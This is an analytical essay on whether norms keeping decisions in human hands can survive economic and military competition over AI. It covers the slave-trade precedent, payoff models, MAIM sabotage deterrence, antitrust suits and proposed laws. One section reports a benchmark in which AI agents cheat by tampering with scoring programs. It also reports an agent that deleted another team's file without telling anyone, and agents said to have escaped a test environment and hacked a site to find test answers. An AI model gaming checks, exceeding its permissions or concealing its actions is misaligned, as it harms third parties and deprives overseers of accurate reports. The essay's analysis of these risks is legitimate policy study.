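Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot charge for. Similarly, AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling vaccines two months earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly. The benefit would have gone to the people whom earlier vaccination kept from falling ill.

The doubt only partly undermines these cases. Replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and drug companies spend billions on trials, so someone could have captured some of the value. Governments also exist partly to provide benefits that no company can sell, which is why they pay for things like vaccines and solar panels. A health ministry that turned down a faster vaccine therefore gave up something it wanted. But AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier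 to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which makes both weaker precedents for AI.

These cases also mostly lacked rivalry. If China cooled the planet, America would be cooler too. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, but Italy could still have built its own reactors. Drug companies do compete to be first, but the same regulators could stop any of them from gaining an advantage by infecting volunteers.

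### Technologies that nobody built

The three cases investigated are a small sample, but there are many more candidates. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned although they looked promising or even inevitable. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

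Maas argues that we underestimate how common such restraint is because people mostly remember the weapons that states built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology must have been unworkable, since states would otherwise have raced to build it. This is a useful warning against the realist habit of explaining every case of restraint by deciding afterward that the technology was useless.

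But a long list of abandoned projects is weak evidence for norms until somebody checks why each one ended. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. A committee abandoned the Soviet Union's early version of the internet, conflicts of interest ended France's hovertrains, and English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. It is also unclear what a state would have gained from Teller's bomb when it could already destroy any city with a smaller one. Maas adds that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, and that this is not true of AI.

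### One case passes

The table applies the three questions to the main candidates, including America's decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

| Case | Was the gain large? | Could the abstainer capture it? | Did a rival stand to take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the slave trade | Yes | Largely | Yes, and rivals did |
| Geoengineering by a large country | Small for its economy | Partly | No |
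| Nuclear power | Yes in some countries | Partly | Hardly |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Yes for the public, disputed by some experts | Doubtful for drug companies | Little, under shared rules |
| Nuclear weapons in Vietnam | Disputed | Yes | Yes, North Vietnam |

Only the slave trade passes all three tests. Vietnam comes closest among the others, but nobody knows whether nuclear weapons would have won the war, and the United States had reason to fear fighting China. Kaufmann and Pape looked for costly moral action by states in general and also found only one case that clearly qualified.

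The British campaign refutes the strong realist claim. Britain, a great power, gave up a large gain for decades while its competitors collected much of it, and the best explanation involves what many of its citizens believed to be right. To defend the claim, a realist would have to show that the gain was much smaller than Drescher, and Kaufmann and Pape, think, or find a material benefit that they missed.

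The evidence does not refute the weak claim. Britain could act on its conscience without risking its security, because after Trafalgar no other navy could threaten it, and losing 1.8 per cent of national income a year in a growing economy is far less serious than losing a war. Where the cost fell directly on consumers, or threatened the cotton industry, Britain abandoned restraint or never attempted it. The shortage of other cases also fits the weak claim, though it is not strong evidence for it, since people rarely agree to forbid what they badly want to do.

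A tradition that states keep for self-interested reasons does not explain this case well, because other states did not hold back for most of the sixty years. British abolitionists had expected other countries to follow their example in 1807, and a purely self-interested government would have reversed the policy when those countries did not. Reputation may have helped sustain the policy later. By 1850 some politicians argued that Britain had identified itself with the cause for so long that giving up would damage its prestige, and this argument helped defeat a motion to withdraw the African squadron.

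Constructivists can claim the case, but it does not fit the explanation many of them give for moral action by states, which tends to emphasise ideals of equal human worth that activists spread from country to country. Kaufmann and Pape found that foreign activists contributed almost nothing to British abolition after its earliest years, and that association with revolutionary France delayed it by a decade. International norms were also mostly an obstacle, because the freedom of the seas protected slave ships under foreign flags. Britain paid for abolition because of the conviction of a religious minority that was trying to reform its own country. That conviction became government policy because neither party could safely ignore the minority's votes.

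## How much would breaking a norm against AI delegation pay?

Britain could afford to give up the slave trade because no other navy threatened it. Realists would expect firms, armies and governments to find it much harder to keep decisions in human hands. Their argument about AI has three premises:

1. A restraint norm lasts only where breaking it does not pay, or where somebody punishes those who break it.
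2. Delegating authority to AI pays.
3. Nobody punishes those who do it.

It follows that a norm against delegation will fail.

The British campaign is an exception to the first premise, but realists can weaken the premise to say that norms usually fail when states gain a great deal by breaking them. The third premise is plausible for now, since a state that hands its tax office to an AI gives its neighbours little reason to retaliate. If the second premise is false, the argument fails even if the others are true, because states would lose nothing by keeping to the norm.

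The gain that matters here is smaller than the whole value of AI. A hospital can let an AI system write prescriptions and have a doctor check each one, which the human-authority norm allows. The gain from breach, *G*, is only what the hospital gets by dropping the check:

*G* = value of AI deciding alone − value of AI with effective human review.

AI could transform medicine while *G* stayed small, as long as doctors could check its work quickly. *G* grows as AI improves, because reviewers then delay more work and catch fewer mistakes.

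### Why delegation should pay

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and resource use. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage, and might go out of business. Training a human expert takes years, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Firms that employ people must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions, and in early 2025 Kulveit and colleagues found few equivalent costs for AI.

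Governments have similar reasons to delegate. An AI system can put a new regulation into effect almost at once and apply it more consistently than thousands of officials would. A country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that gives AI more power. Kulveit and colleagues add the less respectable reason that AI officials, if the government can control them, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

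A loyal automated army and police force could be very valuable to a dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them. Automated forces would end that dependence. So rulers may gain most from breaking the norm in the cases where doing so could harm citizens most.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways competition could weaken restraint. The least scrupulous countries and companies may grow faster than the others, or the more scrupulous may lower their standards to keep up. They think competition might lead society to hand many of its functions to AI whether or not people end up better off.

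Most of the benefit of geoengineering would have gone to the rest of the world, but a firm that delegates to AI keeps the savings, at least at first. Suppose insurers charge 50 to process a claim, and each claim costs them 45, of which 10 pays for human review. They earn 5 per claim. The first insurer to drop the review earns 15. When its competitors follow, the price falls to 40, and they all earn 5 again. An insurer that still pays for human review loses 5 per claim.

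In this example, an insurer gains 10 by dropping the review, whether or not its competitors have already done so. Customers eventually receive the saving, and no insurer ends up richer than it was at the start. An insurer that keeps the review out of scruple forgoes only some extra profit at first, but by the end it is going bankrupt, even though the gain from dropping the review hasn't changed.

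### When delegation saves lives

Delegating authority to AI can save lives without taking any, whereas using a nuclear weapon may save some soldiers by killing other people. When delegation would save lives in this way, the norm against it conflicts with a duty to prevent harm.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down by 93 per cent and those that injured cyclists by 86 per cent, so many of the people who benefited had never chosen to trust a computer with their safety.

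These are Waymo's own figures, although they rest on crash reports that outside researchers can check. The company also raises the human crash rate to allow for injuries nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

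No human approves a Waymo car's decision to brake or turn before it takes effect, and nobody can reverse a collision. People at the company analyse crashes afterwards and report them to the federal road safety regulator.

In Utah's medical pilots, human review starts strict and then loosens. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Nolla Health system that prescribes acne treatments to new patients, from $4.99 a month. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient. From then on, doctors check only a weekly sample.

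An earlier pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. When the Axios reporter requested a normally eligible refill, the system refused and passed the request to a doctor by video.

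By the last stage of the acne pilot, most prescriptions take effect without a doctor seeing them. A weekly sample can reveal a pattern of mistakes but will come too late for many patients. This arrangement is close to delegation as defined here, though the stakes are low and a patient can stop using a cream. The benefits may be substantial. The health law professor Michelle Mello, whose commentary Stanford FSI summarises, says the renewal pilot addresses shortages of doctors and the cost of seeing one.

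A norm limited to government, war, law and the running of firms could leave out taxis and acne creams. But the same conflict would arise inside those fields if an AI system made fewer mistakes than officials in deciding who should receive a disability benefit. An official who insisted on human judgement would then harm some applicants. Dolan's work on General Marshall suggests that a person's aversion to breaking a norm can drop sharply when the breach looks like a duty. Exceptions for clearly beneficial uses would ease the conflict, but each one would make it harder for people to recognise what the norm forbids.

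### Why it may pay less than it seems

Many companies that use AI report that it has so far had little or no effect on their profits. This counts against the idea that every firm without AI is about to fail. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because the profits of a firm that uses AI under human review don't include whatever it would gain by dropping the review. Supporters of delegation could argue that human review is why the results are disappointing.

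There is more direct evidence that unsupervised AI can be harmful. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they were supposed to respect. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

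*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Cheating has also done damage outside such tests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

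Whether such behaviour makes delegation unprofitable depends on what review costs. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one decision, *f* the share of decisions in which a reviewer would have prevented some harm, and *H* what that harm costs the delegator. Dropping the review pays when

*r* > *f* × *H*.

If a review costs 2 and a harmful decision costs 100, the break-even value of *f* is 2 per cent. It is then worth leaving an agent unsupervised if it does harm in 0.8 per cent of cases, but not if it does harm in 4.1 per cent. The real calculation is harder because the rate in 25 test scenarios may differ from the rate in a particular office, and human reviewers miss some harmful decisions.

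*H* also includes only the harm that the delegator bears. The agent's shortcut gave the user the extra space they had asked for, while the harm fell on the team that lost its file. A firm that has stopped reviewing its agents' work may not notice what they are doing, and so will go on believing that delegation is worthwhile.

Liability makes the delegator pay for some of the harm. The acne pilot runs for twelve months under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement relaxes some rules for Nolla Health, but people whom the AI physically harms keep any legal remedy that the agreement does not expressly waive. The state also does not endorse the product. In the breach condition, this liability reduces *G* but does not count as a punishment for delegating, because a company that delegates and harms nobody owes nothing.

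Liability may not always favour human review. If AI systems come to make far fewer mistakes than people, courts and insurers may start asking why a firm still relied on a person. Liability also offers little protection against governments and armies, which are usually much harder to sue than firms.

Rulers have a different reason to hesitate. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that somebody could seize control of an automated army through a backdoor, a cyberattack or instructions planted by an insider. A dictator who replaced untrustworthy generals with AI would therefore have to trust the engineers who built it, at least until AI took over their work too.

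These drawbacks make the second premise doubtful for many decisions in 2026. But most should shrink as the technology improves, and some developers have already reduced cheating to a few per cent of test runs. A norm that survived only because AI was unreliable would weaken as AI became more reliable.

### When handing over control is suicidal

The realist argument assumes that whoever delegates authority to AI gains an advantage, but delegating to a superintelligence could leave them worse off. If nobody could control or correct such a system, building it would be the most complete delegation possible, even if its builders never meant to give up control.

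Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that building superintelligence would be global suicide, because nobody is close to knowing how to harness it. A government that understood this would hold back out of fear for its own survival, even if it had no scruples. They concede that some state might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. At those odds, a purely self-interested government refuses only if it considers extinction more than 19 times as bad as the prize is good, since 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are far worse.

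An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer even if no one retaliated. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts it with a missile, which mainly harms the enemy and endangers its owner only through the enemy's response. The physicists who built the atomic bomb could also expect to be safe if it worked as designed, but a system could reach superintelligence as planned and still turn out to have goals of its own.

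Even so, fear of catastrophe does not guarantee restraint when there is a rival. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. If only your country rushes to build superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and if neither rushes, 10 per cent. When the other country is rushing, you have reason to rush too, because winning lowers the risk and puts you in charge if humanity survives. But when it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the benefit of being in charge.

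This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for self-interest to favour a pause. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. *C* is the harm from losing control, expressed as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

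Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner gets everything, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. Pausing is the better choice if *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, exceeds about 1.6.

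If the rival is racing, pausing is the better choice only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. A state that pauses in this case has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and it reduces the total risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and may lose control itself. So when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does.

Where self-interest is not enough to keep a state from racing, the state's own aversion to racing, *M*, has to make up the difference. The same formulas give the required *M* as a share of the value of a safe win.

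| Cost of losing control (*C*) | *M* needed if the rival pauses | *M* needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A safe win in this model means geopolitical supremacy, so even 0.07 of that is a great deal to give up for a principle. But a state that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as supremacy is good has enough reason to follow the norm out of self-interest alone.

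The result depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023 as evidence that leaders are taking the danger more seriously. The KU Leuven essay concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain from racing. Carlsmith points out that a government that dismisses the risk will rush regardless of what others do, and will not want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

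A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, urged the United States to build superintelligence first, partly for fear of lasting totalitarian rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. That would be a disaster for most Americans, but a leader who wanted to become a dictator might see it as a reason to race.

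### Losses that everyone shares

Self-interest can restrain someone from building a superintelligence because that single act could destroy them. In gradual disempowerment, the harm comes from many separate handovers of authority to AI, and each delegator suffers only a small part of the harm it causes.

Suppose 1,000 equal firms are each considering delegating authority to AI, which would save each firm 10. Each delegation also weakens human influence over the economy, a loss of 50 that the firms and their owners share equally. A firm that delegates gains 10 and loses 0.05 from its own decision. If all of them delegate, each gains 10 and loses 50.

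With *h* for the total harm from one handover and *n* for the number of parties that share it, a firm that expects no penalty holds back only if

*M* > *G* − *h*/*n*.

Here *M* has to exceed 9.95, almost the entire gain, for a firm to hold back. If one firm bore all of the same harm itself, *n* would be 1 and the right-hand side would be −40, so it would hold back without any aversion.

A larger harm adds little to each party's incentive to hold back when so many parties share the harm. Even a manager who expected disempowerment to end in human extinction would know that automating one more department would hardly change the odds, and that refusing would not stop the other 999 firms. That manager would have good reason to support a rule for everyone but little reason to hold back alone.

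Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion about people deciding how much to check what AI tells them. In this theoretical model, delegation habits that suit each user together create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers everyone's standards of knowledge, unless communication and institutional norms prevent it.

Slow losses are also easy to miss. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people keep their wealth, or even get richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Economic growth would then make delegation look like a success. Some of those who delegate would not see the result as a loss. A ruler who no longer needs soldiers' consent gains the power that citizens lose, so for that ruler the harm adds to *G*, and *M* would have to be even larger.

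The gain from delegating may also grow as more people delegate. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace. Fewer people could then review an AI system's decisions, and they would charge more for it. A court that wanted human judges back after twenty years of automated rulings might find that hardly anyone had trained for the job.

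## Why no one retaliates against delegation to AI, and what might replace retaliation

The threat of nuclear retaliation deterred the superpowers because each could be almost certain that the other would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney list the reasons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, and has weapons that would survive the first strike and get through to the attacker. Both sides also knew all of this in advance.

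Wildeford and Delaney use their list of conditions to judge threats against a rival's superintelligence project. For ordinary delegation of authority to AI, the most important are a clear act, an identified victim, quick harm and the means to retaliate.

A ministry rarely hands over authority to AI in one clear act. It may first let officials skip reviewing the AI's decisions in routine cases, then in most cases, and finally stop training anyone to review them. A foreign government that wanted to respond would have to choose which step to respond to and explain why it had accepted the earlier ones.

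A state that wanted to retaliate would also struggle to identify the harm it had suffered. If an AI system wrongly denies people disability benefits, the victims are citizens of the country that installed it. Human rights law has a similar difficulty, since no government responds to a neighbour's torture of prisoners by torturing its own. War is an exception, because a state that lets AI decide when to fire endangers the soldiers across the border, which gives their government an ordinary reason to respond.

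The harm from delegating authority to AI is also usually slow. A nuclear strike would kill huge numbers of people within hours and create immediate pressure to respond. Gradual disempowerment could take decades, and by then the officials who delegated would have retired.

The people harmed by delegation have a reason to retaliate against their own government, but delegation weakens their means of doing so. Labor strikes, for example, become less effective as AI takes over the work. Cold War deterrence, by contrast, relied on weapons that a first strike could not destroy, such as missiles on submarines.

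If one state delegates authority to AI, a rival can still retaliate, most naturally by delegating too. This threat is more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because delegating would benefit the rival, at least in the short run. But it deters the first state only if that state would be worse off if both delegated than if neither did.

### When the threat to copy is enough

Suppose two states decide each year whether to keep humans in charge of some function or delegate it to AI. The table gives invented payoffs for one year, with state A's first.

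| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A delegates | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a single year, each state does better by delegating, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other delegates. But both would be better off if both held back, with 3 each instead of 2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a very similar table to set out the argument for a country racing to AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They reject that argument, partly because a state can influence whether its rival races.

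States that meet the same choice every year can influence each other by threatening to copy. Suppose each restrains until the other delegates, and from then on always delegates. Let *δ* be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *δ*). A state that delegates first gets 5 this year and 2 in every later year. Restraint is at least as good when

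3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 2/3.

So the threat to copy can sustain restraint if both governments value next year's payoffs at least two-thirds as much as this year's. This does not take much patience, since an interest rate of 5 per cent implies a weight of about 0.95. A government that expects to lose office soon may be less patient. The threshold also depends on the invented payoffs. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets nothing, which lowers the threshold to 1/2. They warn readers, however, to trust only the order of their numbers.

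Restraint is harder to sustain if the rival is slow to notice. Suppose a state can delegate for five years before the other responds, collecting 5 each year. Restraint then holds only if *δ*⁵ is at least 2/3, which requires a *δ* of at least about 0.92. A tax office that quietly stopped checking its AI system's decisions could plausibly go unnoticed for five years.

If the first state to delegate keeps its lead forever, it gains by delegating however patient it is. It gets 5 every year instead of 3, and its rival's threat to copy it doesn't deter it, because copying no longer closes the gap. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a related problem for a United States that gains overwhelming power from AI. States usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, which only works if the others will still be able to respond later. A penalty that looks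 serious to the United States today might be trivial once it is far more powerful.

The threat also fails if mutual delegation gives each state 4 a year. A state that delegates first then gets 5 for a year and 4 a year afterwards, which is always more than the 3 it gets under restraint. If its rival retaliates by delegating too, both are still better off than under restraint, so neither has any reason to wait.

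This last case may be the usual one for courts and tax offices. The payoffs are what governments believe they gain, and a government that counts the savings but overlooks the slow loss of human influence will rate an outcome 4 when its citizens would, on reflection, rate it 2. The threat to copy is more likely to work in war. Two armies might each gain an edge by letting AI fire without human approval, then lose it when the other did the same. Both would end up with a higher risk of accidental war. If they understood this, each would have good reason to hold back as long as the other did.

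### Sabotage in place of retaliation

People fear most that superintelligence will give someone a permanent lead, and some strategists want to prevent this by sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that bid for AI dominance would have its project sabotaged by rival states before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

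In their argument, which Hendrycks later restated with a colleague, a state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps even make itself safe from nuclear retaliation. Rivals could not rely on its promises, and they would be in danger if it lost control of the system. They would therefore prefer to disable such a project early, and no state would start one knowing this.

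The sabotage would begin with small, covert operations and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and so build their own successors.

MAIM is supposed to deter mostly by reducing *G*, the gain from breach, because a state that expects sabotage to make its project fail has less to gain from starting it. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Nuclear threats rely instead on deterrence by punishment, which adds to the penalty a state faces after it attacks.

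Critics doubt that states would know when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which looks serious enough to start a conflict over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a fully automated research programme is a very late red line, because it could turn an acceptable use of AI into a decisive advantage before anyone reacted. Laboratories are already moving in this direction. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted that developers were using AI to work more efficiently and warned against letting it improve itself without human involvement (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

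Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own is a specific enough activity to deter. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Their comparison is only partly convincing. A national blackout would be obvious even if nobody had defined the threshold in advance, but a laboratory could raise the share of research done by AI from 80 to 100 per cent without any visible change outside.

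Visibility is therefore a separate problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. The United States might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and sabotaging it.

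Inspections would help, and supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach that it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They argue that their proposal would at least encourage states to talk, set out how they would escalate and build ways to verify each other's claims. They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. These are reasonable grounds for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race, but they don't show that a government would sabotage the right project at the right time.

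The attacks might not work either. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers who discovered tampering with a model in training could restore an earlier copy. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

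Suppose a state values dominance at 1,000 and the project costs 100. Leaving aside other penalties, sabotage deters the state only if the chance of stopping the project is above 90 per cent, because below that the expected gain exceeds 100. The more a state thinks it would gain from superintelligence, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. A threat of wider attacks could make up for unreliable sabotage, but it would bring back the danger of a major war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to carry out its threat.

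Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are more vulnerable than this suggests. Their data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, their security is lax, and a powerful state could cut off their supply of chips for months or years. Protecting against these threats would take time and money that a developer needed for research. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope only to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states have a better arrangement, rather than prevent them permanently. MIRI's war games are therefore less damaging to this modest version of MAIM than to the claim that no state would dare to race.

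Some objections to MAIM also rely too heavily on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney object that attacks are hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They are right about sabotage meant to deny a developer its goal, but an escalation meant as a warning is of little use if the other side cannot tell who sent it.

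### What MAIM leaves alone

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would cover only a small part of the delegation of authority. It would cover a fully automated research programme, in which Hendrycks and Khoja expect human oversight to be minimal. But MAIM's supporters sensibly want states to spare ordinary AI services. No government will risk war because another country lets AI decide benefit claims or run a bank.

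Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that people can also lose control gradually, as a society leaves more decisions to machines. Sabotage would not remedy this, because the loss would be spread over thousands of offices, and attacking the systems that ran them would hurt the citizens the attack was supposed to protect.

Competition may even be strongest in the areas MAIM does not cover. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts think using AI across the economy is as important as having the most capable model. A state that gave up the race to superintelligence could still compete by automating its factories, ministries and armed forces faster than its rivals.

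Both main alternatives to MAIM have the same gap. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each become resilient enough to survive an attack and respond. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. This earlier line could limit delegation in ministries and firms, but only by leaving them with less capable AI.

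### Why companies can't simply agree to hold back

Companies within a country could try to escape the prisoner's dilemma by promising each other restraint. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for AI services sued the companies.

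Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accuse the four companies of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to compete less. The subscribers say slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent other paying customers across the United States. They object to an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

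The threat of litigation can discourage coordination before any judge has ruled on whether the companies did anything illegal, even though a court might find that public statements of support fall short of an agreement. Amodei had recognized this difficulty and suggested in the essay that the government should at least enable such discussions.

The case concerns the pace of AI development, but the same argument would apply even more directly to an agreement to keep humans in charge. If the insurers in the earlier example agreed to keep human review, customers would still pay 50 per claim instead of 40. They could sue over an exact sum, while the benefit of preserving human influence would be much harder to prove in court.

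AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from newcomers. Outsiders can't easily tell restraint that serves the public from restraint that keeps prices high, and the same agreement may do both.

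### Law, liability and access to markets

A law avoids the antitrust problem and can provide much of what foreign retaliation lacks. Legislators can define the forbidden act, inspectors can enter the office where it happens, and a court can impose the penalty within a year or two. If inspectors catch one in twenty of the claims an insurer decides without human review, a fine of more than 200 per caught claim outweighs the gain of 10 per claim, since 0.05 × 200 = 10. The fine also protects an insurer that wanted to keep the review, because its competitors can no longer undercut it by dropping theirs.

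The American rules now in force for the most advanced models require much less. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York make frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models' capabilities and risks. These rules make it easier to see what a company is doing, but they do not prohibit it from delegating any authority to AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a stricter law. Amodei still thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation on risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on self-improving AI, and the overall pace of progress. Stanton reports that the government could block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. One way to limit self-improvement would be a waiting period before a much more capable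 model could help build the next ones.

Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new model do such research, and has postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei argues that voluntary steps like these are not enough, because a single company that refuses to take them can put the public at risk. This is the same problem as the insurers', but with higher stakes. A company that has accepted some delay also has a commercial interest in a law that makes its competitors do the same, but this does not make Amodei's argument wrong.

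Congress has begun to consider such powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which in effect would let the agency ban fully automated AI research. Under the act, a national regulator could enforce the line that MAIM tries to draw between states. With government evaluators inside the companies, it would see far more than a foreign spy could.

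Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect only after 18 months, though the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. The bill may also never become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

These bills, like MAIM, are mainly about the developers of the most advanced models. A bank could stop reviewing its loan decisions while using a model that had passed every test. Rules for banks, hospitals and courts would have to come from the authorities that already supervise them, and each authority would have to decide how much human review was enough.

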